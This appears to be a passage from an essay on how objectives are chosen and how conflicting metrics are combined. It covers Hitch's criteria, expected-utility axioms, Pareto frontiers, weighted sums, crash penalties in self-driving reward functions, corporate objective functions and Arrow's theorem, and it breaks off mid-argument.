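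Hitch illustrated this with a naval example. Suppose a researcher judges a formation of escort ships by the probability that it keeps enemy submarines from getting through. The surest way to stop the submarines is to keep all the ships in harbour. If she adds a constraint that the ships must sail, the answer is probably to pack the escorts very densely, which leaves enough escorts for only a few convoys. She could add another constraint to fix that, but Hitch advised researchers to beware of any criterion that needs repeated constraints to prevent absurd results. The navy escorts convoys to get war supplies across the ocean, and a criterion for escorts has to be consistent with that purpose.

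This is sound advice, but it assumes that the researcher can recognise an absurd result, which requires some other standard. For Hitch, that standard was the flow of supplies. He admitted that nobody knew how to choose the best criteria, but he thought researchers often knew enough to tell good ones from very bad ones.

Hitch looked to economics for help because, according to the abstract of *Combat Problems, Weapon Systems, and the Theory of Allocation*, he knew of no other discipline that had even tried to explore the criteria for judging operations, or how lower-level optimisations relate to higher-level ones. This is consistent with Robbins's view that economics is neutral between ends, since an economist can tell the navy that its measure for escorts works against its aim of moving supplies without having a view on whether the war is worth fighting.

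### Consistent preferences

When people disagree about final ends, one of them can still ask whether the other's preferences are at least consistent. The best-known account of consistency comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). It concerns preferences between lotteries, which give each possible outcome with a stated probability. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with a probability of 1. Write L ≽ M for "L is at least as good as M" in the eyes of the person choosing. In their usual modern form, the axioms are:

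- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
- **Transitivity:** if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- **Continuity:** if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, there is some probability p such that M is exactly as good as getting L with probability p and N otherwise.
- **Independence:** L ≽ M exactly when, for any N and any p above zero, getting L with probability p and N otherwise is at least as good as getting M with probability p and N otherwise.

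The theorem is that someone's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that

L ≽ M exactly when E[u(L)] ≥ E[u(M)]

Here E[u(L)] is the expected utility of L, the probability-weighted average of the numbers for its outcomes. The function u is unique except for its zero point and unit, so au + b also works for any positive a. Critics have attacked completeness in particular, but we can assume for now that all four axioms are reasonable.

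For the manager who ranks the schedules A, B, D, C from best to worst, we can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. To find u(B), we ask her what chance of A, with C as the alternative, would be as good to her as B for certain. If she answers 60 per cent, then u(B) = 0.6.

Suppose she would also rather have an even chance of B or C than a 40 per cent chance of A with C otherwise. By independence, we can replace B with the gamble she considers equally good, so the even chance of B or C is worth the same to her as a 30 per cent chance of A (half of 60) with C otherwise. She has therefore preferred a 30 per cent chance of her favourite schedule to a 40 per cent chance of it. This criticism doesn't depend on anyone else's values. She has to change one of her answers, but the axioms don't determine which one.

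The four axioms leave the objective open too. The other manager, who ranks the schedules in the order C, B, D, A, can satisfy them all with u(C) = 1 and u(A) = 0. The manager who cares only about getting D can also satisfy them. Even someone who would rather see the world destroyed than have a scratched finger can have consistent preferences.

Even a complete set of utilities doesn't reveal what the person cares about. If the first manager had cared only about average profit, she would have answered 43 per cent, because B earns 30 more than C and A earns 70 more. Her answer of 60 may mean that she dislikes taking risks with the firm's income. But she would also answer 60 if she didn't mind risk and marked A down from 100 to 80 for upsetting customers, since B would still be worth 30 more than C but A would be worth only 50 more. "Maximise expected utility" therefore doesn't give anyone an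 objective, because the utilities summarise preferences the person already has.

In *Weighing Goods*, the philosopher John Broome (1991) argues that even consistency cannot constrain preferences without some judgement about their content. In his example, a man called Maurice prefers Rome to a climbing holiday because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers climbing to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences seem circular. But Maurice can reply that staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is a different option from staying at home when he could have gone climbing, and only the second is cowardly. He then has four options instead of three, and his preferences among them are not circular.

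Maurice's distinction may be sensible, but if people could count any difference, they could escape every charge of inconsistency the same way. Broome concludes that consistency limits people's preferences only if some differences are not worth caring about. I think this is a serious problem for those who accept consistency as a standard and reject all criticism of ends. They need to say which differences may count, and if they answer "whichever ones the person cares about", the standard would rule nothing out.

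### Making a vague end precise

People often begin with an end too vague to rank options by. The delivery firm's owners may want to "treat customers well", which doesn't yet favour any schedule. *Ends and Means in Planning* argues that planners may have to restate such an end in specific terms before it can serve as a criterion. In McKean's example, an oil company that wants the cheapest way to store petroleum without spoiling it has to decide what counts as spoiling. It could judge by the gum content after two months or after six, or by sediment, colour or ash, and an expert could list a dozen more possibilities.

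In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, the philosopher Henry Richardson (1994) describes how people reason about such choices by specifying their ends. Specifying an end means, roughly, adding relevant detail about who, what, when or how, so that anything that satisfies the new version also satisfies the old one. The owners might specify "treat customers well" as "treat them well by telling them truthfully when their parcels will arrive". Telling the truth is part of treating customers well, whereas buying more vans would only be a means to it. The owners are therefore reasoning about the end itself, which the instrumental view seems to rule out.

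They could also have chosen "treat customers well by giving them whatever earns the highest survey score". Under Richardson's test, they choose the version that best fits everything else they care about and their judgements about particular cases. They can also revise those concerns and judgements to fit the version. If the survey version would lead them to flatter customers or hide delays, they may reject it or decide that they mind hidden delays less than they thought.

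Reasoning about an objective includes considering what pursuing it would lead to and what people would have to give up. In *No Highway to High Purpose*, Wohlstetter (1960) criticised Americans who wanted a statement of national purpose without considering how to achieve it or what they would have to give up. He observed that nearly everyone wanted to survive, but that a country that wanted only survival could reduce the danger of nuclear attack by giving the Communist states anything they might otherwise take by force. Most Americans would refuse to do this, so they evidently wanted democracy and independence as well as survival. He concluded that people have to work out a purpose from many connected and partly conflicting desires.

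He also mentioned that several eminent Englishmen, who were not Communists, had suggested accepting that bargain. They saw the same implication and drew the opposite lesson. Two thoughtful people can test an aim by its implications and still disagree about it, depending on what else they care about.

A defender of Hume could say that specification only uncovers what someone wanted all along. This is sometimes true, but a vague wish to treat customers well may not contain an answer about survey scores until the owners think about it. The more serious limit is that a person with cruel aims could specify them carefully and make them fit together. Criticising that person requires saying that the aims themselves are bad.

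### Ends that may be mistaken

Realists about value hold that some ends are mistaken whatever anyone wants. Parfit's best-known example is a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt just as much, and he has no odd beliefs about Tuesdays. His preferences can satisfy every axiom, but Parfit thinks he is irrational because the fact that a pain comes on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less.

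Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies that people find the man irrational because they imagine someone much like themselves, who will scream on Tuesday and regret his choice. If we fill in the story so that his attitudes fit together, she argues, he is very strange but isn't making a mistake. The two sides agree about everything the man believes and does, so no further fact about him will settle whether he is irrational.

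Many philosophers doubt that there are facts about value. J. L. Mackie (1977), in *Ethics*, argued that such facts would be unlike anything else in the world, and that deep moral disagreements look more like the result of different ways of life than of different perceptions of one truth. But this doubt also threatens the instrumental view, because saying that a manager ought to take effective means to her ends is also a claim about what she ought to do. Korsgaard argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) that people cannot have a reason to take the means unless they have some reason to pursue the end. An instrumentalist can avoid this by saying only that people tend to take the means to what they want. But that is a claim about psychology, and on that view a manager who ignored her own ends would be unusual but not irrational.

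Kantians try to criticise ends without relying on separate facts about value. Immanuel Kant held in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that one must never treat people merely as means. On Korsgaard's reading, a person who pursues an end treats it as worth pursuing because she has chosen it, and so treats her own capacity to choose as a source of value. Since other people have the same capacity, she must value it in them too. This last step is the weakest, because an egoist can agree that his choices make things matter to him but deny that other people's choices make anything matter to him.

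Morse and Kimball's book contains a case that seems to need such a criticism. They ask how to compare bombing enemy cities with bombing enemy ships. They are wary of using money, because a building's price may differ greatly from its value to a nation at war. They suggest counting the months of labour the enemy would need to replace munitions, factories and ships. They write that destroying housing is perhaps less important unless it makes munitions workers less efficient.

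On this measure, the deaths of the people in the houses don't count in themselves. Better data would not change that. The measure is already quite specific, and an air force could apply it with perfect consistency, so a critic has to say that those people's lives matter apart from their effect on production. Morse and Kimball name the effect of bombing on morale as something numbers leave out, and their warning that some units of measurement prejudge the problem also applies to their own unit.

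Readers can accept this criticism without deciding between Parfit, Korsgaard and Street, since most people already care about civilian deaths. Parfit and Korsgaard add that someone who didn't care would be wrong, but their arguments for this are much more disputed than the criticism. Those arguments are also strongest for agony and killing, and give the delivery firm little help in choosing between schedules A and C unless one schedule deceives customers or endangers drivers.

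### The analyst and the objective

If people can criticise objectives in these ways, an analyst need not treat the client's objective as beyond discussion. Hitch (1960), in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, went further and claimed that there is no essential difference between means and ends, or between levels in the hierarchy they form. In his view, analysts could help at high levels as well as low ones, and often had to help at a high level to be of any help at a low one. They had to clarify and define the objectives they maximised, without dogma and without hoping that some authority would supply the answer.

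Another RAND paper, *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, makes the first point with the phrase "one man's means is another man's objective", using contractors and subcontractors as its example. A subcontractor's whole objective may be to build a part that the contractor wants only as a means to an aircraft. The air force in turn wants the aircraft for some mission. Being at the top of one person's list therefore doesn't exempt an aim from analysis. According to the paper, a good analysis still begins and ends with the air force's objectives, but the analyst may refine them along the way.

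Hitch's claim is right about most of the objectives that analysts receive, but it doesn't show that all ends are means. Something the owners want for its own sake is still a final end for them, even if their accountant treats it as a means. An analyst can't ask what a final end is good for, but she can ask whether it is clear, whether it fits with the client's other ends, and whether the client would accept what it implies.

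An operations researcher can argue about an objective without having the authority to choose it. Morse and Kimball seem to disagree with Hitch, since they insist that the researcher should not make the decision. The executive has to add considerations such as politics, morale and tradition, which the researcher cannot express in numbers. But the researchers in the dispute over guns helped by arguing for a better measure, and left the decision to others.

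People also have a practical reason to argue about ends less often. *What is a rational choice* discusses an American system of public budgeting that called for officials to agree explicitly on final objectives. Followers of the political scientist Charles Lindblom objected that this caused useless friction, and preferred to let people bargain over means. The article accepts that talk of goals can make every compromise look dishonourable and that no scientific test can rank goals, but it still considers some reference to ends necessary. The delivery firm's managers might well agree on schedule B for different reasons, but they would need to discuss their ends again when someone proposed a fifth schedule.

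The choice of objective therefore lies outside the optimisation, if "the optimisation" means the calculation that starts from f and ends at x*. But the two managers can still reason about that choice. They can correct each other's forecasts, find inconsistencies, make vague aims precise and point out implications that the other hadn't considered. If they still disagree, an instrumentalist will say that neither is mistaken, and a realist will say that one of them may be, but neither philosopher can tell the firm which schedule to adopt.

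The calculation can also help people reason about the objective it started from. When Hitch's researcher minimises submarine penetrations, she gets a fleet that never leaves harbour. Because this answer is optimal by her measure, she learns that the measure is a bad one.

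## What to do when metrics conflict

The two managers at the delivery firm could agree that profit and customer satisfaction should both count. They would then need a way to combine the two measures, because no schedule is best on both. Several common methods lead to different schedules from the same forecasts, because each contains a priority between profit and satisfaction, sometimes one that is easy to miss.

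### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

The managers can make one decision without any such priority. Schedule B earns 60 (in thousands of dollars a week) with a satisfaction score of 60, while D earns 55 with a score of 50. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. In symbols, if higher is better on each of the metrics f₁ to fₘ, x dominates y when

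fⱼ(x) ≥ fⱼ(y) for every j, and fⱼ(x) > fⱼ(y) for at least one j

B dominates D, so managers who want more of both metrics can drop D without deciding what a point of satisfaction is worth in dollars.

We cannot use dominance to choose among A, B and C, since each pair involves a gain on one metric and a loss on the other. These three form the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option dominates. Going from A to B gains 20 points of satisfaction and costs $40,000 a week. Going from B to C gains another 30 points and costs another $30,000 a week.

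A schedule on the frontier is not necessarily better than one off it. A is on the frontier and D is not, but A does not dominate D, and a manager could sensibly prefer D because customers are happier with it. If the drivers refuse to work schedule B, D returns to the frontier.

Dominance also rules out fewer options as people add metrics. If B takes 400 hours of driving a week and D takes 350, a firm that counts drivers' hours can no longer discard D. If someone scores 1,000 options at random on unrelated metrics, an average of about 7 will be undominated with two metrics and about 29 with three. With enough metrics, nearly every option is undominated, and the managers have to use some other method for almost all of the choice.

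### Speed and overshoot in a controller

Engineers face the same kind of conflict when they design a controller. Imagine a robot arm that has to move 10 centimetres to a mark. Many such machines behave roughly like a weight on a spring with some friction, which engineers call a second-order system. Two numbers describe the motion. The natural frequency ω is how fast the arm would swing without friction, and the damping ratio ζ expresses how strongly the controller resists swinging. If ζ is between 0 and 1, the arm goes past the mark before it comes back, and the overshoot as a fraction of the distance is

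exp(−πζ / √(1 − ζ²))

The arm overshoots by about 25 per cent (2.5 centimetres) when ζ = 0.4 and by about 5 per cent (about half a centimetre) when ζ = 0.7. But the steadier arm is slower. With ω at one radian per second, it first reaches the mark after 3.3 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for the other.

Neither setting dominates the other on these two metrics. Some settings are easy to reject. For example, an arm with ζ = 1.5 is slower than one with ζ = 1, and both avoid overshoot.

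Engineers often describe this as a conflict between speed and stability, although both arms are strictly stable, because their swings die out. Whether there is a conflict can depend on how they measure speed. The swings shrink in proportion to exp(−ζωt), which falls to 2 per cent in about 10 seconds when ζ = 0.4 and in less than 6 seconds when ζ = 0.7. If the arm must come to rest before it can grip something, ζ = 0.7 is both steadier and faster. The time it takes to first reach the target matters more if the arm only has to knock something over.

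An engineer who minimises a single performance index instead of weighing the two metrics directly is still deciding how much overshoot to accept, even if the index has no term for overshoot. One common index is the total squared error over time, which is lowest at ζ = 0.5, where the overshoot is 16 per cent. Another multiplies each squared error by the time elapsed, so that late errors count for more. It is lowest at a ζ of about 0.6, where the overshoot is 10 per cent.

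In his editorial *What is optimal?*, the electrical engineer Lotfi Zadeh (1958) questioned whether engineers should insist on optimal systems. He warned against making "a fetish of optimality" and against trusting a system too much because it was optimal by definition (recounted in Systems, Man & Cybernetics, 2015). An engineer who selects one criterion leaves out others that matter for performance. Zadeh thought that several numbers might describe performance better than one, though they would be harder to work with.

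Zadeh returned to the subject in *Optimality and non-scalar-valued performance criteria* (1963). In *Remembering Lotfi Zadeh* (IEEE Systems, Man and Cybernetics Magazine, 2018), Bart Kosko explains that Zadeh stopped assuming engineers can rank every pair of systems and settled for a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked. Dominance is one such order. MathWorks, an engineering software company, cites Zadeh for the concept of a "noninferior" solution, another name for a point on the Pareto frontier.

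Obermayer and Muckler, citing both of Zadeh's papers, called the choice of a performance index arbitrary. An index has to be a single number, but they thought that even quite simple systems usually had to be described in several aspects. They suggested that it might be pointless to work hard to find the control law that was best in one narrow sense.

An experiment shows how a single metric can mislead. Leonard compared mathematical models of human operators with the smallest average squared error that such models could achieve. The operators came close to the minimum except when controlling the ailerons, which roll an aircraft, in a simulated chase with an F-80 fighter. The subject had been controlling the ailerons loosely and concentrating on pitch. Someone who looked only at the aileron error would have called this poor flying, but it may have been a deliberate trade-off.

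The US Air Force had a similar argument about its bombers in the late 1940s. According to *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, advocates of the B-29 stressed its speed and advocates of the B-36 stressed its range, and designers generally had to give up some of one to get the most of the other. To work out how much speed the Air Force should trade for range, the paper considers the purpose each served. Speed and altitude affected how many aircraft the enemy would shoot down, while range affected losses on the ground and how much the United States depended on its allies for bases.

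An exchange rate between metrics can come from a higher goal, if people share one and can estimate the effects on it. Sometimes they can also find a new option that eases the conflict. By the end of 1947, a committee was recommending that tankers refuel bombers in the air, which let the Air Force have a faster bomber without giving up as much range. The tankers cost money, so the new system was not better than the old one on every metric.

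### Adding the metrics together

If no new option turns up, the managers at the delivery firm might give each metric a weight and add the results. With a weight of w on profit and 1 − w on satisfaction, the schedules on the frontier score:

- A: 100w + 40(1 − w) = 40 + 60w
- B: 60w + 60(1 − w) = 60
- C: 30w + 90(1 − w) = 90 − 60w

A and C tie when the weight on profit, w, is 5/12. A comes first when w is higher, and C when it is lower. B never comes first, because it beats A only when w is below 1/3 and beats C only when w is above 1/2. A manager who gives the two metrics equal weight as a compromise will choose A, which has the least satisfied customers of the four.

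The weights imply an exchange rate between the two metrics. Here a point of satisfaction is worth (1 − w)/w thousand dollars, or $1,400 when w = 5/12. Someone who prefers B to A gives up $40,000 for 20 points, so she must value those points at $2,000 or more each. If she also prefers B to C, she turns down 30 points to keep $30,000, so she must value those points at $1,000 or less each. No fixed exchange rate is consistent with both preferences.

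The manager may think it more important to turn angry customers into contented ones than contented customers into delighted ones. She can express this by putting a lower price on each point as satisfaction rises. If she values each point up to 60 at $2,500 and each further point at $500, B comes first. No weighted sum can represent this view, whatever the weights, and people who use one often don't realise that they have ruled it out.

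There is a case for excluding B. If the firm ran schedule A for three weeks out of every seven and C for the other four, it would average $60,000 a week, the same profit as B, with a satisfaction score of about 69 instead of B's 60. The firm should therefore reject B if only averages matter and it can switch schedules freely. But good weeks may not make customers forgive the bad ones, and a firm that must keep to one schedule cannot alternate between A and C.

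The units also matter, though they made no difference when the firm ranked schedules by profit alone. With equal weights and profit in thousands of dollars, A scores 70 and C scores 60. With profit in tens of thousands, A scores 25 and C scores 46.5. Changing the units reverses the ranking, so "equal weights" has no definite meaning until someone specifies them.

### Rescaling the metrics

A popular remedy, called normalisation, is to rescale each metric so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1, which removes the units. Among the four schedules, profit ranges from 30 to 100 and satisfaction from 40 to 90. Schedule A scores 1 on profit and 0 on satisfaction, and C scores the reverse, so they tie if the metrics have equal weights.

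Unfortunately, the scale now depends on which options are on the list. Suppose a planner adds a schedule that earns nothing and has a satisfaction score of 40. Nobody would choose it, since A has the same satisfaction score and earns 100. But adding it stretches the profit scale, which puts C first. If the planner instead adds a schedule that C dominates, earning 30 with a satisfaction score of 0, A comes first.

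| Schedules on the list | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Implied price of a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | $1,400 |
| The same, plus one with profit 0 and satisfaction 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.30 | $2,000 |
| The same four, plus one with profit 30 and satisfaction 0 | 1.44 | 1.10 | 1.00 | about $780 |

Normalisation with equal weights treats the whole range of one metric as worth the whole range of the other. In the first row, it makes $70,000 of profit equal to 50 points, or $1,400 a point. When the worst profit on the list falls to zero, the 50 points equal $100,000, or $2,000 a point. The price of a point has risen by more than 40 per cent, although the managers have learned nothing new about what satisfaction is worth. Anyone who controls the list can use this to get the schedule they want.

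The managers can prevent this by fixing the scales in advance. For example, they could set the profit scale at $0 to $100,000 and the satisfaction scale at 0 to 100 points, whatever schedules people propose. With equal weights, a point of satisfaction is then always worth $1,000, and A comes first. The managers still have to justify the scales, because a profit scale of $0 to $200,000 would make each point worth $2,000 and put C first.

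### Floors, strict priority and satisficing

People often find it easier to state a minimum than a weight. Maximising profit with a satisfaction floor of 50 gives B, the schedule that no weighted sum could select. But this method rules out any schedule below the floor, however profitable, even one that earned a million dollars a week with a score of 49.

The cost of a floor depends on the other options. Any floor above 40 and no higher than 60 leads to B and costs $40,000 a week compared with A. That is $4,000 for each of the 10 points the managers asked for, or $2,000 for each of the 20 they get. Raising the floor from 50 to 60 costs nothing more, but raising it from 60 to 61 costs another $30,000 because only C meets the higher floor. A manager who picks a round number without checking these prices could easily pay far more for a point than she thinks it is worth.

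Under strict priority, the managers rank the schedules by one metric and use the other only to break ties. If satisfaction comes first, they choose C, and if profit comes first, they choose A. This method doesn't need a weight or a floor, but if satisfaction comes first, one more point of it outweighs any loss of profit. Exact ties are rare, so the second metric rarely affects the result.

Softening this by treating close scores as ties can leave the managers without a best schedule. Suppose they put satisfaction first but let profit decide when two scores are within 10 points of each other. Compare C, with a profit of 30 and a score of 90, with two new schedules: E, with 50 and 82, and F, with 70 and 74. E beats C because their scores are close and E earns more, and F beats E for the same reason. But C beats F because its score is 16 points higher. The managers' preferences therefore form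 a cycle, which breaks the axiom of transitivity.

Satisficing, Herbert Simon's term, means setting a good enough level for each metric and taking the first option that meets them all. If the managers want a profit of at least 50 and a satisfaction score of at least 45, both B and D qualify. A manager who looks at D first will choose it, even though B is better on both metrics. Specialists criticise goal programming, a related method that minimises the shortfall from a set of targets, because it can also select a dominated option.

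Accepting this may be reasonable when searching takes a lot of time or effort. A planner who needs a schedule by the evening cannot compare millions of them, and two minimum levels are easier to set than an exchange rate. But the order in which she looks affects the result, so always starting with last year's schedule favours keeping things as they are. If she already has both B and D in front of her, she has no good reason to choose D.

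### Progress and crashes in self-driving research

Researchers who train self-driving cars have to combine many metrics, including progress, collisions and passengers' comfort. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, where reward is a number that the designers attach to what happens. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the reward functions in 19 published papers, 10 of them closely. For 9 of those 10, they could work out how the total reward for a crash compared with that for other outcomes.

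They first compared leaving the car parked with a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination. They assumed that anyone affected would rather leave the car parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the drive that ended in a crash a higher total, because the reward for covering half the distance was larger than the penalty for crashing.

They then asked how much risk of a crash each function would accept in exchange for completed trips. If p is the chance that a trip succeeds, driving and staying parked are equally good when

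G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the total reward. For example, suppose a completed trip of 10 kilometres earns 1, a parked car earns 0 and a trip that ends in a crash halfway earns −10. The equation gives p = 10/11, so the function accepts one crash for every ten completed trips, or about one every 105 kilometres. To require 100,000 kilometres between crashes, the designers would have to give the crash a score of about −10,000.

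Knox and colleagues compared the nine published functions with American crash statistics. None required safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's, and even the most cautious would approve of a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, made by multiplying the rate for their age group by 37, but only an enormous error would change the result. One of the nine functions was for a racing video game, so the standards of real roads don't apply to it.

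The designers set low crash penalties because a program that is still bad at driving will crash often, and if the penalty is too high it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept this, but they recommend starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level as the program improves. Otherwise, a penalty chosen to help the program start learning is also used to judge it once it drives well.

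Probably none of the researchers thought a crash was worth so few trips. Eight sets of authors told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had adjusted the weights or the metrics by trial and error until they were satisfied with how the program drove. The weights therefore partly reflect how a particular program learned in a particular simulator. A better optimiser or longer training could bring the car's behaviour closer to exchange rates that nobody meant to endorse.

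Overlapping metrics can distort the weights too. If a function penalises both collisions and repair costs, it counts damage to the car twice. The delivery firm would likewise give satisfaction extra weight if it added a column for complaints, because the two columns measure much the same thing.

Knox and colleagues suggest converting every outcome into money, so that designers can add them without separate weights. They found this more practical than they had expected. Governments already use a "value of statistical life", which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,160 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, they would together pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death, which is the value the US Department of Transportation used in 2020. Publishing such values helps people debate the trade-off between money and safety,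 but what people will pay for safety also depends on how much money they have.

Even with good weights for each metric, simply adding the metrics together may be wrong. Knox and colleagues imagine one car that always stops halfway to the destination and another that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting out. Both make the same progress on average. They would rather use the second for their own commutes, and most passengers would probably agree, because half a journey is seldom worth half as much as a whole one.

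*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that self-driving car researchers still pay too little attention to reward design, including how to combine objectives and resolve conflicts between them. It adds that the right balance depends on the region, the weather and whether the car is in a city.

### A single objective for companies

Some economists think a company should avoid these problems by having only one objective. Jensen (2001), in *Value Maximisation, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, argues that nobody can maximise in more than one dimension, so purposeful behaviour requires "a single valued objective function". He opposes the usual form of stakeholder theory, which holds that managers should serve everyone with a stake in the company, such as investors, employees, customers and neighbours.

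His first claim is right about the delivery firm, since no schedule has both the highest profit and the highest satisfaction. But it doesn't follow that a manager must combine profit and satisfaction into a single number to act with a purpose. She can reject D because B dominates it, set a minimum for satisfaction and choose B, and she can explain each step.

Jensen could reply that her choices still amount to a ranking, and that anyone can turn a consistent ranking of a few schedules into numbers, such as 3 for B, 2 for A and 1 for C. This is true, but the numbers only record what she has decided. The reply also fails for strict priority if both metrics can take any value on a continuous scale, even though a manager could follow that rule with perfect consistency. Each level of satisfaction would need its own stretch of numbers, to leave room for higher and lower profits, and the number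 line cannot hold that many separate stretches.

Even if a company needs a single objective, that objective could be a weighted sum of profit and satisfaction, so Jensen needs a further argument for choosing market value. He says that two centuries of economics imply that society is best off when each firm maximises its total market value, provided there are no monopolies, all goods have prices and there are no externalities (effects on people outside the transaction). Noise from delivery vans at five in the morning is an externality, so the argument doesn't apply directly to a firm that can earn more by delivering that early.

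*Shareholder Wealth Maximization and Social Welfare* divides the argument for a closely related claim about shareholders' wealth into four stages and criticises it on utilitarian grounds, judging it by its effects on everyone's welfare. This criticism challenges Jensen's preferred objective, but a company could accept it and still want only one objective.

Another version of Jensen's paper, *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2015), recommends "enlightened value maximization", in which managers consider all stakeholders and decide trade-offs among them by the firm's long-run value. Under this rule, the delivery firm would keep improving satisfaction as long as each extra point added more to its long-run value than it cost. The rule treats satisfaction only as a means, so it would not suit owners who value satisfaction for its own sake.

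His better argument is about accountability. A manager with several objectives and no stated rule for trading them off can defend almost any decision by pointing to whichever metric improved. At the delivery firm, she could defend A by its profit, C by its satisfaction and B as a balance between them, so the owners would have no way to tell whether she was doing her job well. They could deal with this by adopting a single objective, but also by setting a written minimum for satisfaction and holding her to it.

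Mitchell, Weaver and colleagues (2016), in *Stakeholder Agency and Social Welfare*, defend giving corporations several objectives. They observe that social welfare itself seems to have many dimensions, and they want companies to engage directly with their stakeholders' different goals. This gives managers more freedom, but they still have to choose between the goals when they conflict.

That difficulty is the main theme of *Stakeholder Theory and the Challenge of Welfare Economics* (2025). Directors who follow the stakeholder model must harm some people to benefit others, and those affected might include everyone alive or yet to be born. If the directors go by those people's actual preferences, welfare economics offers methods for balancing the preferences in a disciplined way.

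These methods also need priorities. *Interpretations of Stakeholder Theory* points out that choosing a formula for social welfare requires value judgements. It describes a common view among welfare economists that saying Jones gets ten times as much from a hot meal as Smith gets from a game of golf really means that we ought to trade the two at ten to one. A company could let its shareholders vote on such questions, but Kenneth Arrow's theorem on collective choice limits what any voting rule can achieve.

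Jensen's critics are right that a company can have several objectives, but it then needs a rule for trading them off, as Jensen argues. Maximising market value is one such rule. Under it, each point of satisfaction is worth whatever it adds to the value of the firm.

### Before or after seeing the frontier

People can state their priorities before the search for options or after seeing the frontier. In *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, a philosophical article about algorithms that have to be both accurate and fair, Champion (2025) separates this question from whether the search itself uses priorities. She calls a search "biased" if it aims at the one point on the frontier that matches a given set of weights or limits, and "unbiased" if it looks for points all along the frontier and leaves the choice for later.

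Champion argues that biased and unbiased searches both reliably find points on the frontier, so wanting to avoid dominated options is no reason to prefer either. She cites an experiment by Liu and Vicente, who trained programs to predict people's salaries accurately while limiting disparities by gender or race. In some parts of the frontier, the unbiased method found better points for gender and the biased method found better points for race.

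A biased search takes less work for someone who wants only one answer, but an unbiased search usually maps the frontier in more detail and can take in new data without starting again. Evenly spaced weights may also give a poor picture of the frontier, as Champion notes. If the delivery firm tries eleven weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, it gets C five times, A six times and B never, so its managers might conclude that no compromise exists.

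Champion thinks that people who know what trade-off they require have good reason to state it in advance, and that those who cannot state it precisely can learn from seeing the frontier. Fonseca and Fleming (1993) had similarly argued for producing a range of solutions when nobody knows beforehand how to combine the metrics, so that the decision maker can see what is possible before choosing.

Seeing the frontier helps because people are often bad at stating exchange rates in the abstract. The managers may not know what a point of satisfaction is worth, but may know at once whether they would pay $40,000 a week to move from A to B. Champion also mentions "knee" solutions, where the frontier bends sharply and a small further gain on one metric requires a large loss on another. Someone without clear preferences may well want to stop there. But calling the gain small and the loss large means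 comparing points with dollars, so even this advice assumes a rough exchange rate, unless the bend is so sharp that any plausible rate gives the same answer.

Waiting also has a drawback. A manager who already favours B can look at the frontier, propose a floor of 50 and present it as a principle. Another manager might honestly propose a floor of 61, discover that the last point costs $30,000 a week and lower the floor to 60. Both end up with B, and both chose their final floor after seeing the costs. The owners can tell them apart more easily if each manager has to write down a floor before seeing the costs and give a reason for any later change.

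## Whether conflicting values fit on one scale

The managers have to supply an exchange rate, a floor or an order of priority, whether they decide before or after seeing the frontier. If one of these were right, careful managers who disagreed would know that at least one of them was mistaken. The economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about combining people's preferences bears on whether there is a right choice, if we replace the people with criteria.

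### Combining rankings

Suppose the delivery firm is considering three new schedules, X, Y and Z, and knows only how each criterion ranks them, from best to worst:

- Profit: X, Y, Z
- Speed: Y, Z, X
- Satisfaction: Z, X, Y

The managers might prefer whichever of two schedules wins on more criteria. X then beats Y (on profit and satisfaction), Y beats Z (on profit and speed), and Z beats X (on speed and satisfaction). These preferences are circular, so no schedule is best. The Marquis de Condorcet found this problem in majority voting in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Kenneth May used the same pattern in 1954 to explain why people's preferences in experiments were often circular.

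Arrow asked whether any other method would do better. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applies his conditions to the criteria by which scientists choose between theories, such as accuracy and simplicity. For the delivery firm, they are:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the method works for any combination of rankings by the criteria.
- **Ordering:** the result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
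- **Pareto:** if every criterion ranks one schedule above another, so does the overall ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of two schedules depends only on how the criteria order those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single criterion always gets its way when it ranks one schedule above another.

Arrow's theorem is that no method meets all five conditions when there are three or more options.

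Independence is the least obvious of these conditions. Suppose the firm gives each of four schedules 4 points for coming first on a criterion, 3 for second, 2 for third and 1 for last. If the schedules rank X, Y, V, W on profit and Y, X, V, W on each of the other two criteria, Y beats X by 11 points to 10. If a new forecast then drops Y to last place on profit, Y falls to 9 points and X wins. The points method therefore breaks independence, because the winner changes even though X and Y stay in the same order on every criterion.

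The circular rankings also show why some criterion must become a dictator if a method meets the other four conditions. Call a group of criteria decisive if the overall ranking follows the group whenever its members agree. Suppose profit and speed are decisive together. Both rank Y above Z, so Y comes above Z overall. The method must also place X, which leaves two possibilities:

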